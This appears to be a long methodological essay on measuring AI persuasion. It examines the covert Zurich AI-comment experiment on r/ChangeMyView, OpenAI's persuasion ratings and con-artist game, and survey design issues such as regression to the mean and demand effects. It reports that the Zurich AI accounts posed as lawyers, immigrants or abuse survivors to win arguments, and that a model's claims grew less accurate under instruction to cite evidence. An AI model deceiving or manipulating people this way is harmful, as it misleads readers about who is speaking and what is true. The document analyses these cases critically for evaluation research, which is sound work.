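A proper validation would measure whether texts that the Oracle rates highly persuade people more than texts it rates poorly. If they did, likes would have some credibility as a proxy for persuasion. None of the tasks that Singh and colleagues use to defend the word "persuasion" measures this.

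### The Zurich experiment

People on r/ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the opinion, and the original poster can award a delta to any comment that shifts their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there. The researchers, who remain anonymous, summarised their results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

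The setting has advantages over earlier studies of AI persuasion, which often relied on paid participants who knew that researchers were observing them. The Zurich researchers wanted to know how people respond to AI-written arguments in ordinary life, on subjects they cared enough about to raise themselves.

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI saw only the post. In the personalised condition, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's earlier activity. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas.

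The moderators complained that the researchers had experimented on people without consent and broken the forum's rules. The researchers maintained that "an unaware setting was necessary", as Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university issued a formal warning but declined to block publication. The researchers then decided not to publish the full paper after the public backlash and a threat of legal action from Reddit.

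The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478. The personalised comments won a delta on 18% of these, the generic ones on 17% and the community-aligned ones on 9%. The human baseline was about 3%. The researchers concluded that AI was between three and six times as persuasive as people on the forum.

### What a delta records

A delta has several advantages over a like. It comes from a particular person who has already written down an opposing view, so we have some record of what she thought before. She also has to say publicly that a comment affected that view. A delta is therefore a retrospective self-report, and an unusually informative one, since posters usually explain what persuaded them.

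A delta doesn't show how far someone's view moved. The extended abstract reproduces a discussion between people on the forum, in which the poster argues for paying more to teachers of subjects that schools struggle to staff. The poster awards one delta to thank a user for raising factors the poster had ignored, and another when accepting that all teachers should earn more. Neither delta shows whether the poster still wants extra pay for teachers of those subjects. Asking for the poster's view before and after the discussion could have distinguished a complete reversal from a minor concession.

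Deltas also depend on the forum's customs. Awarding one is a way to show good faith, so some posters may award them generously, which makes deltas overstate persuasion. Other posters may change their minds but never return to the discussion to award a delta, so deltas can also understate persuasion. It is impossible to tell from the counts which is more common.

The posters are also unusual. Ho quotes the forum's description of itself as a "place to post an opinion you accept may be flawed". Posters who accept this are probably easier to persuade than people who meet an argument they didn't ask for. This also affects the human commenters' success rate, so it matters less for comparing AI with people than for estimating how often AI would change minds elsewhere.

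### The deleted posts

The researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts, or 55%. These posts disappeared after the AI had commented on them, so the comments may have influenced which posts remained. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, argues in *do not worry about ethical implications* that dropping them is "classic post-treatment bias" and could explain the entire result.

Deleted posts could inflate the success rate. If AI comments persuade 10 of 100 posters, the success rate is 10%. But if 50 of the unpersuaded posters lose interest and delete their posts, 10 of the remaining 50 posts show a delta, and the apparent success rate is 20%.

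The extended abstract doesn't give the number of deltas on the deleted posts, but it has enough information to estimate the worst case. If the three conditions were the same size, each had about 159 surviving posts, and the three success rates give about 29, 27 and 14 deltas, or 70 in total. If the deleted posts had no deltas, the overall success rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%.

| Condition | Reported rate (surviving posts) | Approximate deltas | Worst case (all posts) |
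|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 29 | 8.1% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 27 | 7.6% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 14 | 4.1% |
| All three | 14.6% | 70 | 6.6% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | – | – |

Munger's claim is therefore too strong. Even if every deleted post was a failure, the AI comments won deltas at more than twice the rate of the human baseline. The true gap is probably larger, because at least one of the 583 posters likely gave a delta before the post disappeared. If the human baseline also leaves out deleted posts, this worst case understates the gap even more, because it counts deleted posts as failures only for the AI.

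As a rough check, The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports totals for the whole campaign. The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. If about 70 of the deltas belong to the 478 analysed posts, the other 1,300 or so comments earned about 67, or 5%. These totals include comments from outside the analysed experiment, and some comments may never have been seen, since Ho reports that Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts within the first two weeks.

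The worst-case calculation does not support the claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. Across all posts, the ratio could be as low as 2.4. For the community-aligned condition, 14 deltas on about 354 posts would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 2.4% to 6.5%, a range that includes the human baseline.

The missing posts also weaken the comparison between the three conditions, which was the only randomised part of the study, because different kinds of comment may have led different kinds of people to delete their posts. In any case, the personalised comments' lead over the generic ones amounts to about two deltas, which is far too few to show that personalisation helped.

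The researchers also planned to check every comment by hand. Munger quotes a passage saying that they would delete any comment that was ethically problematic or mentioned that an AI had written it, and discard the post. A comment that said an AI had written it would probably not have won a delta, so discarding those posts would also raise the success rate.

### The human baseline

No one randomly assigned posts to AI or human commenters. The human figure comes from replies that people happened to write, which differ from the AI's in ways that have little to do with persuasive skill.

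One difference is that replies compete for deltas. Suppose every post attracts 30 direct human replies and every poster gives a delta to exactly one of them. Only 3.3% of replies then earn a delta, even though every poster has changed their mind. A low success rate per reply may therefore just reflect a large number of replies.

Replying quickly could also raise the AI's delta count without any additional poster changing their mind. The AI replied after a random delay centred on 15 minutes, when posters were probably still reading and few people had answered. If it made a good argument first, a person who would have made the same argument an hour later could no longer win a delta for it.

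The researchers anticipated part of this problem. They report that their results held up when they controlled for the time between a post and each comment, and were similar across topics and levels of readability. They also counted human successes generously, crediting a direct reply if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion beneath it. The extended abstract gives no figures for the response-time check, so it is hard to judge how strong that check is. Adjusting for time also would not account for differences in effort, since many people write a quick reply, whereas the AI wrote a full argument every time. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the AI comments and found a median length of 226 words.

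The strongest evidence on effort comes from a comparison with individual users. The researchers looked at people who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and counted as experts those who had won at least 30 deltas before that year began. The personalised comments had a higher success rate than 98% of these experts. People with that record presumably know how to write a good reply and often make the effort. But they chose which posts to answer and when, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of their arguments.

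Many of the AI's comments also made false personal claims. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience, such as being a lawyer, an immigrant or a survivor of abuse. Munger objects that a false story written to suit the argument may well persuade better than the truth, and considers the ranking against human users "completely meaningless". This is a good objection if the purpose is to find out whether AI makes better arguments than people do, but it goes too far if the purpose is to estimate what a malicious user could achieve, because such a user could also lie and could produce long arguments at almost no cost.

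A stronger design would have left a random selection of posts without any AI comment, then compared the share of posters in each group who gave a delta to anyone. This would show whether the AI had changed minds that human commenters would not have. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, also worry that some of the posters may have been bots, though they don't estimate how many. No baseline could rule this out.

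### What the experiment tested

The Zurich results come from a whole system for producing comments. For each post, AI models wrote 16 candidate replies. Another model compared them in pairs, eliminating the loser each time, and the researchers posted the winner. A person who asked a chatbot for one reply might get a much weaker argument.

Generating 16 replies and picking the best is a realistic test of what a serious influence campaign might do, since anyone running one could do the same. But the success rate can't be attributed to a particular model, because the replies in the generic and personalised conditions came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Jaidka and Ahmed point out that the released comments aren't labelled by model or condition, so outsiders can't separate them.

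The community-aligned condition used a model trained on comments that had won deltas, but it won only about half as many deltas as the generic system. Imitating successful comments may reproduce their style without their substance. The gap may also exist because the community-aligned condition used GPT-4o alone, while the generic system used a tournament between three different models.

### Deltas and karma

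The AI accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, a score that rises when other users upvote a comment. The extended abstract rightly reports this as a sign of engagement, separate from the persuasion results.

Anyone reading a discussion on r/ChangeMyView can add to a comment's karma by upvoting it, but only someone who held the disputed view can award a delta to report having abandoned it. Every direct reply has to disagree with the post, so many upvotes probably come from readers who already disagreed with it, just as the slogan for the congestion charge got likes from people who already supported the charge.

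Dividing the karma by The Decoder's totals gives at least 5.6 points per comment and about 73 points per delta. An evaluator who had only the karma total would know that readers approved of the comments, but not whether the AI had persuaded 1% of posters or 20%.

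## Is asking people which argument is more persuasive any better?

Evaluators can show people an argument and ask how convincing it is instead of counting reactions. This avoids some problems with likes, because everyone in the study answers, including the majority who would not have reacted to a post, and no delivery algorithm or earlier vote affects the scores. But people can judge an argument without reconsidering the issue. A driver may admire a clever case for the congestion charge and still oppose the charge as firmly as before. Ratings measure perceived persuasiveness, which poorly predicts which of two messages changes more minds.

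### OpenAI's ratings

Ratings once helped determine whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could release a model. Its rules allowed release only if the model's risk was "medium" or lower after safety measures, and persuasion was one of four risk categories. OpenAI (2024) classified its o1 model as "medium" risk for persuasion in a safety report, the *OpenAI o1 System Card*.

For one of the tests behind that rating, OpenAI collected posts from r/ChangeMyView with human replies that it describes as persuasive, then had its models reply to the same posts. In 3,000 evaluations, evaluators read a post with either a human or a model reply and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. Unlike a delta, these scores couldn't record anyone giving up a view, because the evaluators hadn't written the posts.

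OpenAI reported that GPT-4o and the o1 models were in roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. It defined the percentile as the probability that a randomly chosen model reply scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. The *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the same range for o3-mini.

This percentile doesn't show how large the gap in scores was. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a probability of 85% puts the models' average about 1.5 standard deviations above the human average. On the five-point scale, that could mean averages of 2.8 for the models and 2.5 for humans if the standard deviation is 0.2 points, or 4.0 and 2.5 if it is 1 point.

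A percentile also doesn't show how many people an argument persuades. Suppose each human reply to a post persuades at most 1% of readers. A model reply that persuades 1.2% ranks above all of them. If the human replies each persuade between 20% and 40%, a model reply that persuades 25% ranks low, but it persuades about twenty times as many readers as the first one. OpenAI's human replies may well have been good, but we can't tell that from the percentile.

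Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for confusing perceived with actual persuasiveness, and warn that its tests could greatly overestimate or underestimate the danger. The warning also applies to OpenAI's reassuring conclusion that o1 did not outperform top human writers. People might give a plain, factual reply mediocre scores for persuasiveness even if it changes more minds than an eloquent one.

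### Head-to-head votes

OpenAI also asked people to pick the more persuasive of two short political messages by different models, as if they had seen both on social media. Both messages argued for the same side and came from the same prompt. The prompts specified strategies including sarcasm, disparagement, logical argument and going viral.

In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. OpenAI tested a version of o1 without the final safety training because the finished model refused to write political persuasion. Eight weeks later, OpenAI reported that o1 won 53.3%. The order reversed, perhaps because OpenAI had updated GPT-4o or by chance. It takes over 1,100 independent votes to distinguish 47.1% from an even split.

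A win rate near 50% shows that people find two models about equally persuasive, which would also be true if neither persuaded anybody. Voters have to choose between the messages they see, so one message wins even when neither would change anyone's mind.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) used votes to compare models with people. The researchers staged 192 debates about British politics between 13 students and nine set-ups of three language models. Seven crowdworkers judged each of 1,386 pairs of excerpts, which gave 9,702 votes. All nine model set-ups ranked above all 13 students.

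This result is less impressive than it sounds because the students were computer science undergraduates who had to argue for both the left and the right, and some said they were unfamiliar with the difference. Beating them in a vote doesn't show whether a model is better than a practised campaigner.

Individual voters also disagreed a great deal, with agreement of 0.188 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overall ranking was nevertheless stable, and left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning voters produced nearly the same order. Robinson and colleagues take this as support for combining many votes. It does show that the ranking is reliable, in that another group of voters would probably produce a similar one. But the arguments people judge more persuasive may still not be the ones that persuade them more.

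Robinson and colleagues compared the votes with the debates' results under formal rules, in which a debater loses by conceding the opponent's claim or withdrawing their own. A student ranked first under these rules but only 15th in the votes, while the model set-up that won the votes ranked 13th under the rules. This suggests that voters reward polish more than sound argument. However, each model decided whether it had conceded, so one that rarely conceded had an advantage. Neither ranking measures whether any listener's opinion changed.

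### Do better-rated messages change more minds?

Health campaigners faced this question long before AI evaluators did, because they often choose between draft advertisements by asking people to rate them. In a 2018 review, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe collected 151 pairs of messages that had been both rated and tested for actual persuasion. The better-rated message was more persuasive in only 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. With 151 pairs, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 66%.

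An earlier meta-analysis seems to contradict this. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) combined 40 results in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. After correcting for measurement error, they found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. They concluded that such ratings are valuable when planning a campaign.

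Both findings can be true, because the correlation of 0.41 comes from comparing people and O'Keefe's 58% comes from comparing messages. In an example with invented numbers, eight people each read one of the two earlier posts about the congestion charge, either the rousing slogan (Post A) or the reply to drivers' objections (Post B). They rate the post out of 10 and their support for the charge out of 100.

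| Reader's initial view | Support without any post | Post A: rating | Post A: support | Post B: rating | Post B: support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 20 | 4 | 20 | 3 | 30 |
| Leaning against | 40 | 6 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Leaning in favour | 60 | 8 | 60 | 7 | 70 |
| In favour | 80 | 10 | 80 | 9 | 90 |
| **Average** | **50** | **7** | **50** | **6** | **60** |

Across the eight readers, ratings and support correlate at 0.90, far higher than the correlation Dillard and colleagues found. Yet a campaigner who went by ratings would choose A, which changed nobody's mind, over B, which raised support by 10 points. The correlation is high because people who already favour the charge rate arguments for it more highly.

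Smokers who already want to quit tend to rate antismoking advertisements as more persuasive than committed smokers do. They are also more likely to quit later, so a study that followed both groups would find that high ratings predict quitting even if the advertisements had no effect.

To find out whether ratings rank messages correctly, researchers have to correlate each message's average rating with its measured effect. O'Keefe did this for 35 studies and found an average correlation of −0.05, or practically zero. This correlation across messages is easy to confuse with the correlation across people. O'Keefe himself, in a 2018 review, treated a strong correlation across people as a sign that ratings would pick the right message. Chen and colleagues write that perceived and actual effectiveness are rarely correlated, which fits the evidence on messages but not the evidence on people.

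Professional judgement doesn't seem to solve the problem. Broockman and colleagues (2024) found that political practitioners are poor at predicting which messages will persuade the public. The marketers in Singh and colleagues' study had similar trouble with engagement, as their budgets barely tracked their ads' results.

### The case for ratings

The success of real public health campaigns doesn't show that ratings identify the more persuasive advertisements, though Davis and Duke (2018) argue in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns* that it supports using ratings to plan campaigns. Even if planners chose the advertisements by their ratings, the rejected ones might have worked just as well.

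Another defence is that researchers can ask people what effect a message has on them, such as whether it makes them want to quit smoking, instead of whether it is convincing in general. Baig and colleagues (2021) found that smokers' answers to such questions predicted their later quitting behaviour, with coefficients of 0.36 to 0.66. This helps identify which smokers are likely to quit, but it doesn't show that the answers identify the best message, since a smoker who is about to quit may say that any advertisement makes her want to.

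*Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* uses data from two surveys of about 200 people each. The data fit the idea that finding a message effective leads to persuasion better than they fit the reverse. If that is right, ratings don't just reflect that people have already changed their minds. But people's earlier views could still influence both their ratings and their later attitudes.

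The strongest evidence for ratings comes from a randomised trial. In *Examining the Longitudinal Relationship between Perceived and Actual Message Effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson O'Shea and colleagues assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either anti-vaping advertisements or control videos, three times over three weeks. According to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), advertisements that seemed more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping later. That paper presents the trial as evidence against the critics, but it is not a neutral source, because the "persuasive advantage" in its title is a difference in ratings.

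Random assignment lets Ma and colleagues measure whether the advertisements worked, which most studies of ratings can't do. But they couldn't randomly assign which teenagers found the advertisements convincing, and those who did may have been less tempted by vaping to begin with. Even a good result for one set of advertisements would be only one case, compared with O'Keefe's 151 pairs.

O'Keefe's 58% may also understate how accurate ratings are, because experiments can rank messages in the wrong order too. If two messages differ in their true effects by 0.05 standard deviations, and 200 people read each, the experiment will rank them correctly only about 69% of the time. If all 151 pairs were like this, ratings that picked the better message 71% of the time would agree with the experiments in just 58% of pairs (0.71 × 0.69 + 0.29 × 0.31 = 0.58). Ratings may therefore be better than a coin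 toss at choosing between similar messages. They could also be good at identifying terrible ones, which researchers have little reason to include in such comparisons. But an evaluator who wants to know how persuasive a model is needs the size of its effect, which ratings would not provide even if they ranked every message correctly.

### "Did this change your mind?"

Evaluators can also ask people whether an argument changed their view. Unlike a rating, this retrospective self-report at least concerns the reader's own opinion. Evaluators could ask everyone in a study privately, which would avoid the problem of posters who never return to the forum to award a delta.

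People can accurately report whether an argument changed their minds only if they remember what they thought before. Someone whose support for the congestion charge rose from 40 to 48 may honestly say that nothing changed. Someone who learned an interesting fact may report a change but give the same level of support as before. If many people shift slightly, the share who report a change could be close to zero despite a sizeable average effect.

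A respondent also has to know what caused the change in her view. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, the neutral control group moved about as far as the GPT-4 group. Some people in both groups could truthfully have reported a change, but that would not have been evidence that GPT-4 persuaded them. Saying that their view changed also doesn't show which way they moved, and an irritating argument can push people away from its conclusion.

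### When a meta-analysis mixes ratings with opinions

Research summaries that appear to be about changes of opinion can also include ratings. Of the ten comparisons between language models and human persuaders that Hölbling and colleagues coded as measuring attitudes, two used ratings of how effective a message seemed. Both come from a study of pro-vaccination messages written by GPT-3, an early model. Hölbling and colleagues knew that ratings were the weaker measure and used them only when a study had no measure closer to a change in belief or behaviour.

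Their average difference of 0.02 standard deviations therefore combines answers to different questions. The results also varied widely, and about 76% of that variation can't be explained by chance. To explain it, Hölbling and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts each result from the language model, the topic and whether people read a single message or had a conversation.

Based on the coefficients, the predicted advantage over human writers is 0.442 standard deviations for a conversation with GPT-4 about health. Switching to a single message subtracts 0.494 and switching to GPT-3 adds 0.219, which leaves a predicted advantage of 0.17. Only the two comparisons based on ratings have that combination. The predictions for all the other single-message comparisons are slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.10. GPT-3 thus seems to write better single messages than people do only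 where researchers asked for ratings.

This doesn't prove that ratings make language models look more persuasive than they are, because the vaccination study also differed from the others in its topic and messages. Hölbling and colleagues warn that their statistical model has too many factors for twelve results. That caution also applies to their surprising finding that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4 after accounting for topic and format. Two of the five results for the older models are ratings, while none of the GPT-4 results are.

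Combining attitudes with intentions and behaviour is easier to justify. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared outcomes within 317 studies and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar for all three. If one message changes attitudes more than another, it will usually change intentions more too. Being rated more persuasive may not predict an advantage on any other outcome.

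### Language models as judges and targets

Some evaluators replace human raters with a language model, as Singh and colleagues did with the Oracle in PersuasionBench. This is cheap, but a judge model that perfectly imitated human raters would also reproduce their mistakes about which messages work. A useful check would compare the judge's verdicts with measured changes of opinion. In a 2025 test, Singh and colleagues came close to this by having models predict people's final opinions, but a model could score well by repeating their initial opinions. A harder test would use pairs of messages whose effects an experiment has already measured, and count how often the judge picks the more effective one. Human ratings scored 58% on this test.

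OpenAI has also tested persuasion with a language model as the target. In one game, a model playing a con artist tries to talk GPT-4o into handing over some of an imaginary $100. OpenAI (2025) reported in the *OpenAI GPT-4.5 System Card* that GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, more often than any other model. But it often asked for just two or three dollars, so deep research, OpenAI's research agent, took more money overall. The ranking of models therefore depends on whether one counts successful conversations or total dollars, and GPT-4o's willingness to give away imaginary money is weak evidence about how people would respond.

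In its GPT-4.5 report, OpenAI rated the model "medium" for persuasion based on two such games, without any human ratings. OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering its approach, because real-world risk also depends on how people personalise and distribute content and on repeated exposure. It later removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks.

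## Does a before-and-after survey measure changed opinion or obliging answers?

A pre/post survey records people's views before and after they encounter an argument, so researchers don't have to rely on participants to rate the argument or remember what they used to think. But answers can change without persuasion, because they drift between surveys and because some participants may give the answer they think the researchers want. A control group accounts for the drift. Obliging answers are harder to correct for, especially when a chatbot has just spent ten minutes arguing for one side.

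### A strong design

The large study with the AI Security Institute that Simon describes is a good model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with British adults recruited through Prolific. They counted 76,977 participants but identified 42,357 separate individuals, because some people took part more than once.

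After passing a short writing test, each participant received a random political issue from a set covering 707 stances, balanced between left and right. The participant rated three statements about the issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. In most treatment groups, they then discussed the issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers had told the model which position to argue for and which of eight strategies to use, such as telling stories or giving facts and evidence. Participants could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average. Afterwards they rated the three statements again. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

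Hackenburg and colleagues adjust the persuasive effect for the answers participants gave beforehand. They report it in percentage points, meaning points on the 0–100 scale, not the share of people who changed sides.

| What participants received | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| A 200-word message by GPT-4o | 6.1 points |
| A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points |
| A conversation with GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 8.6 points |
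| A conversation with Grok-3 | 9.1 points |
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 | 10.5 points |
| A conversation with GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 11.8 points |
| A conversation, averaged over all conditions | 9.4 points |
| A conversation under the most persuasive conditions | 15.9 points |

Among participants who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, the average effect was 15.2 points, and the most persuasive conditions reached 26.1.

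How developers train a model after its initial training seems to matter more than its size. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but they differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate from the trend across models that ten times more computing power would add only 1.6 points. Telling a model to use facts and evidence gave an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Information about the individual participant added just 0.43 points, which is too small for a study with a few hundred people per group to detect.

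The measure doesn't show whether a model persuades honestly. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checks, compared with 78% when they gave it other instructions.

### Why a change from before to after is not enough

Suppose a hundred residents each have steady support for the congestion charge of 40 out of 100, but their mood and attention vary, so on any given day half of them answer 30 and half answer 50. Researchers who want to test a chatbot on firm opponents invite only the fifty who answered 30, then ask them again after a chat about travel. About half now answer 30 and half answer 50, so the group's average rises from 30 to 40 although nobody has changed their mind.

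Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. People selected for an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one next time, because the first was extreme partly by chance. If similar residents go from 30 to 48 after a chat about the charge, the chatbot caused only 8 points of the 18-point before-and-after change.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot that always argued against their initial position. On a scale where higher scores are closer to the chatbot's side, the average rose from 25.4 to 35.8. Every participant started on the opposite side from the chatbot, so regression to the mean would have moved the average in the chatbot's direction. No group went without persuasion, so one can only estimate how far. If answers spread equally widely both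 times, the expected second answer without any persuasion is

M + ρ × (first answer − M),

where M is the average opinion in the whole sample and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of answers. M is about 50 here, because Liu and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of supporters and opponents. With a correlation of 0.85, the expected second answer is 50 + 0.85 × (25.4 − 50) = 29.1. Regression to the mean would then account for 3.7 of the 10.4 points. It could account for all of them only if the correlation were as low as 0.58, which would be surprising for answers given in the same session. The chatbot probably did persuade people, but by an unknown amount.

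The missing control group doesn't undermine the study's main finding. Liu and colleagues randomly introduced the same model, GPT-4o, as either American or Chinese to test whether people resist a chatbot they believe is foreign. The label made no detectable difference to how far opinions moved, and this comparison is still valid because regression to the mean affects both groups equally.

Selecting the conversations with the largest shifts creates the same problem as selecting the most extreme people, because many of those shifts will be due to luck. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this by using a statistical model to predict which combinations of language model, training and instructions would work best, then testing each prediction on conversations that weren't used to make it. Their figure of 15.9 points is the measured effect of the 500 conversations with the highest predictions.

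### Anthropic's 2024 study

In the 2024 study whose data Singh and colleagues used, Anthropic also asked participants for their opinions before and after they read an argument by either a model or a person. Chen and colleagues accept that this measures actual effectiveness, but they object to how Anthropic compared human and AI arguments.

People who read human arguments were much more likely to have taken part more than once. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) cites earlier research finding that experienced participants tend to react less to experimental treatments, so the human arguments may have looked weaker than they were.

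Anthropic also compared human and AI arguments across all claims together instead of separately for each claim. Suppose any argument moves people by 1 point on an easy claim and by 0.2 points on a hard one, whoever wrote it. If 80% of the people who read AI arguments get the easy claim, but 20% of those who read human arguments do, the AI arguments average 0.84 points and the human ones 0.36. The AI seems more than twice as persuasive, although it has no advantage on either claim. Whether this bias occurred depends on how Anthropic assigned claims to participants. Chen and colleagues found the design unclear and say only that the bias is possible.

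### What the first question adds

If random assignment makes the groups comparable, researchers could skip the first question and compare final answers. The reason to ask it is precision, as the example with Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev showed. Researchers can adjust for starting opinions by predicting each person's final answer from their first. If the two answers correlate at ρ, the first explains a share ρ² of the variation in the second. The adjustment therefore multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by

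1 − ρ².

In a study with 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the effect without the first question is 30 × √(2/500) = 1.9 points. If ρ is 0.85, including the first question reduces the variance to 28% of what it was and the standard error to 1.0 point. The margin of error falls from nearly 4 points either way to about 2. Without the first question, researchers would need about 1,800 people per group to get the same precision.

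The gain depends heavily on ρ. When ρ is 0.5, the standard error falls only from 1.9 to 1.6. Subtracting the first answer from the second, instead of adjusting for it, multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ). This is almost as good as adjusting when ρ is 0.85, but worse than ignoring the first answer when ρ is below 0.5.

In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025), also asking the question beforehand cut the standard error by 31% to 48% in the nine experiments that compared separate groups. By the formula, this corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.72 to 0.85. The reductions were largest among participants from Prolific, where Hackenburg and colleagues also recruited.

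### Does asking first change the final answer?

Someone who has just rated her support at 40 may feel she should give a similar number again. The first question might also draw her attention to the issue or reveal what the study is about. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston tested for these problems in 2021. According to Jordan and colleagues, they ran six experiments with and without an initial question and found no significant difference in the effects. They recommended asking beforehand whenever possible. A study needs about 1,000 people to reliably detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations without the first question, and between 200 and 600 with it.

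Jordan and colleagues then repeated four of these experiments and added two others. They ran each of the six in three samples, with 13,163 people in total. Effects were smaller with the initial question in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The average reduction was 20%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The 2021 experiments may have been too small to reveal this. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking the initial question in most studies, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias.

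The recommendation to ask the first question depends on sample size, since a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. Suppose the true effect is 8 points and the first question lowers the estimate by 20%, or 1.6 points. With 500 people per group, the typical error, which combines bias and random error, is about 1.9 points with or without that question. With 5,000 per group, it is 1.6 points with the question and 0.6 without it. A very large evaluation might therefore estimate the effect more accurately without the question. If the bias shrinks every model's effect by the same proportion, the question won't change their ranking.

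The shrinkage probably comes from people trying to be consistent, though the evidence is only suggestive. Jordan and colleagues asked participants whether their view had changed since the first question. Among those whose answers had changed, 39% reported the change correctly, half said that nothing had changed, and 11% reported a move in the wrong direction. This is also strong evidence against relying on people's own accounts of whether an argument moved them. The shrinkage was large among participants who correctly reported whether and how their answers had changed, and close to zero among the rest. This fits the consistency explanation, since people can only stick to a first answer they remember. However, Jordan and colleagues warn that the treatment influenced who answered accurately, which could have produced the same pattern.

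### Obliging answers

Participants who try to stay consistent with their first answers make a persuader look weaker. A demand effect, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and adjust their answers to match, could make it look stronger. A control group doesn't remove the demand effect, because only the treatment group hears the chatbot argue for the congestion charge. If those participants conclude that the researchers want them to support the charge, the measured effect will include answers given out of politeness.

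Mummolo and Peterson tested how much such guesses matter by giving the answer away. They repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people. One of these tests whether people prefer a news story when it comes from an outlet friendly to their party. Before the experiment, some participants learned nothing about its purpose and others read the researchers' hypothesis. If participants want to oblige, the experiment's effect should be larger among those who know the hypothesis:

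(treatment − control, told the hypothesis) − (treatment − control, not told).

On average, this difference was indistinguishable from zero. In one survey, Mummolo and Peterson told different participants to expect opposite results, and that made no detectable difference either. They then offered some people a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the bonus increased one experiment's effect by 14 percentage points and another's by about 5. The bonus had no detectable effect among participants from the survey company Qualtrics.

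Some participants might have guessed the purpose without help. Mummolo and Peterson looked at people who had correctly guessed the hypothesis of an earlier experiment in the same survey. These people's reactions to the next experiment were 6 percentage points stronger than other people's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the difference were real and entirely due to obliging answers, it would have raised the average effect from about 18 points to 21.

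In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), the economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth measured demand effects differently. They deliberately changed what participants in 11 standard tasks believed about the researchers' aims, to see how far this could shift their behaviour. The resulting bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they take as a sign that demand effects are usually modest.

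This finding is compatible with Mummolo and Peterson's null result because the two teams measured different things. If a hint raised everyone's answers by 4 points, de Quidt and colleagues would detect it, but Mummolo and Peterson would not, because the gap between treatment and control would stay the same. In a chatbot study, the hint comes from the chatbot and reaches only the treatment group, so the shift that de Quidt and colleagues measured is more relevant. With a standard deviation of 30 points, a shift of 0.13 standard deviations is about 4 points, which could be a substantial part of an average effect of 9.4 points, but not all of it.

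### Do these findings apply to chatbots?

Participants in Mummolo and Peterson's experiments had trouble working out what the researchers wanted. Each person saw only one version of the material and would have had to imagine the others. Only about a third could pick the right hypothesis from a list without help, and many failed to pick it even after reading it beforehand. By contrast, people who have just argued with a chatbot about the congestion charge know which side it argued.

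*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a blog post, discusses Sood's argument that Mummolo and Peterson found no demand effects because participants weren't reading carefully. Mummolo and Peterson themselves consider inattention a likely part of the explanation. Inattention is less likely to prevent demand effects in a chatbot study, because participants have been following the conversation. Liu and colleagues, for example, required them to type at least ten words in every turn, which is hard to do otherwise.

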